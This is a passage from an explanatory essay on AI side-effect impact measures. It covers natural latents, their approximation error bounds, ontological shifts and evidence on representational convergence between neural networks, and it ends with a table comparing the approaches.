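Mediation means that the two observations are independent once we know Λ. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium. Two separate regions have the same temperature, which we can estimate very accurately from either region, and their detailed states are nearly independent given that temperature.

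In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the latents may be different. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must contain anything the two observations share, and redundancy means that they share Alice's latent. Without redundancy, the guarantee fails because Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent.

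In the vase example, the observations could be two photographs of an undisturbed room, taken an hour apart. Each photograph shows whether the vase is whole, but the dust and air move unpredictably in between, so a natural latent would contain the vase's condition and leave out the dust and air. Natural latents come closer than any other candidate to explaining why a description should include vases and not molecules. But the latent must also contain every other lasting thing that both photographs show, including a scratch on the floor that nobody cares about.

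The redundancy test also leaves out some things people care about. Nobody could tell from a photograph whether a bucket contains the widow's bathwater, so that fact fails the test, as does a crack visible in only one of the photographs.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but whether the latent includes the vase depends on that division. If the two observations are the left and right halves of one photograph, and the vase stands on the left, the right half carries no information about the vase, so the latent omits it. Photographs from before and after the robot's collision would not work either, because the vase's state differs between them. A designer would have to find the latent in undisturbed rooms and then compare its value in the outcome and the baseline.

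That comparison needs a separate measure. The theorem determines a natural latent only up to relabelling, and relabelling could still reverse how a count of changed features ranks two acts, as in Miller's example. Splitting states also remains a problem. If both photographs are sharp enough to show how the shards lie, their arrangement becomes part of the latent, which changes the score given by relative reachability or empowerment.

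In practice the conditions hold only approximately. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with an error of ε<sub>med</sub> bits, and Alice's satisfies redundancy with an error of ε<sub>red</sub> bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and repeats this with the same coin. The two batches nearly always agree, and ε<sub>red</sub> is 0.058 bits. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

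Even an error as small as 0.12 bits can include the complete loss of an important distinction, because entropy is an average and rare events contribute little to it. If a room contains poisonous gas one time in a thousand, the distinction between gas and ordinary air carries only 0.011 bits, so a translation could lose it completely and stay well within that error. This seems a serious limitation for an impact measure, because the most important side effects may be among the rarest.

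The theorem is probably more useful for ontological shifts. If the old world model predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains everything they have in common, then a penalty based on a natural latent still has a counterpart in the new model. This would preserve the variables but not the distance, so it would meet only part of Yudkowsky's requirement for a distance that works in every model. De Blanc's search procedure has no such guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell guarantee that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it, and the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the new model makes different predictions about the chosen observations.

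### Agreement between trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between neural networks as evidence that concepts converge in practice. The best-known version of this claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that an ideal representation reflects the statistical structure of the world, and that models approach it as they improve, whatever their design or type of data. If the hypothesis were true, a designer might measure distances in that shared representation instead of choosing an encoder, though Huh and colleagues were not proposing an impact measure.

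The original test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model embedded the images and a language model embedded the captions. For each pair, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each embedding space and counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size can inflate some similarity scores. Wide networks can look similar by chance when there are few samples, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling which image went with which caption and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

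Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity between embeddings, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

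An impact penalty depends on the distances between states, not only on which states are nearest. Suppose one network places the baseline at 0, a room with the lamp off at 1 and a room with a broken vase at 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Each state has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. With the earlier rewards of 10 for the short path and 9 for the detour, and μ at 0.2, the short path yields 9.4 under the first network and 8 under the second, so the robot breaks the vase if its designer picked the first network and takes the detour if the designer picked the second.

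Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a much larger collection of possible neighbours. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

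The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data also kept a much higher overlap, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues therefore concluded that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

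A household robot could avoid the gap between images and text by using only vision models. On a set of ordinary photographs, the distances in two vision models had a correlation of about 0.95 when both models came from the same family, and 0.82 when one came from DINOv2 and the other from DINOv3. This is the best evidence here for a shared distance, though the comparison did not test whole and broken vases. Models that agree closely might also all miss a difference that matters, such as the one between an heirloom and its replica.

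These tests have no exact equivalent of splitting states, but the larger collections come close because they require models to agree on finer distinctions. Agreement between images and text broke down on those larger collections. The designer would still have to choose the networks, the layers, the images and the measure of similarity.

| Approach | Registers the vase but ignores air? | Same score after splitting states? | What the designer still chooses |
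|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes, if the sensors detect the vase and the robot can't control the air | Only if all states split alike | Actions, sensors, noise and horizon |
| Human power | Yes, with suitable goals | Yes, if the goals carry over unchanged | People, goals and model of human error |
| Time to return to the baseline | Only after someone groups the states | No, it can rise | Grouping, direction and policy |
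| Natural latents | Yes, if both observations show the vase | No, if both observations show the new detail | Observations and a measure of change |
| Agreement between networks | Untested for whole and broken vases | No direct test; image–text agreement falls with finer detail | Networks, layers, images and similarity measure |
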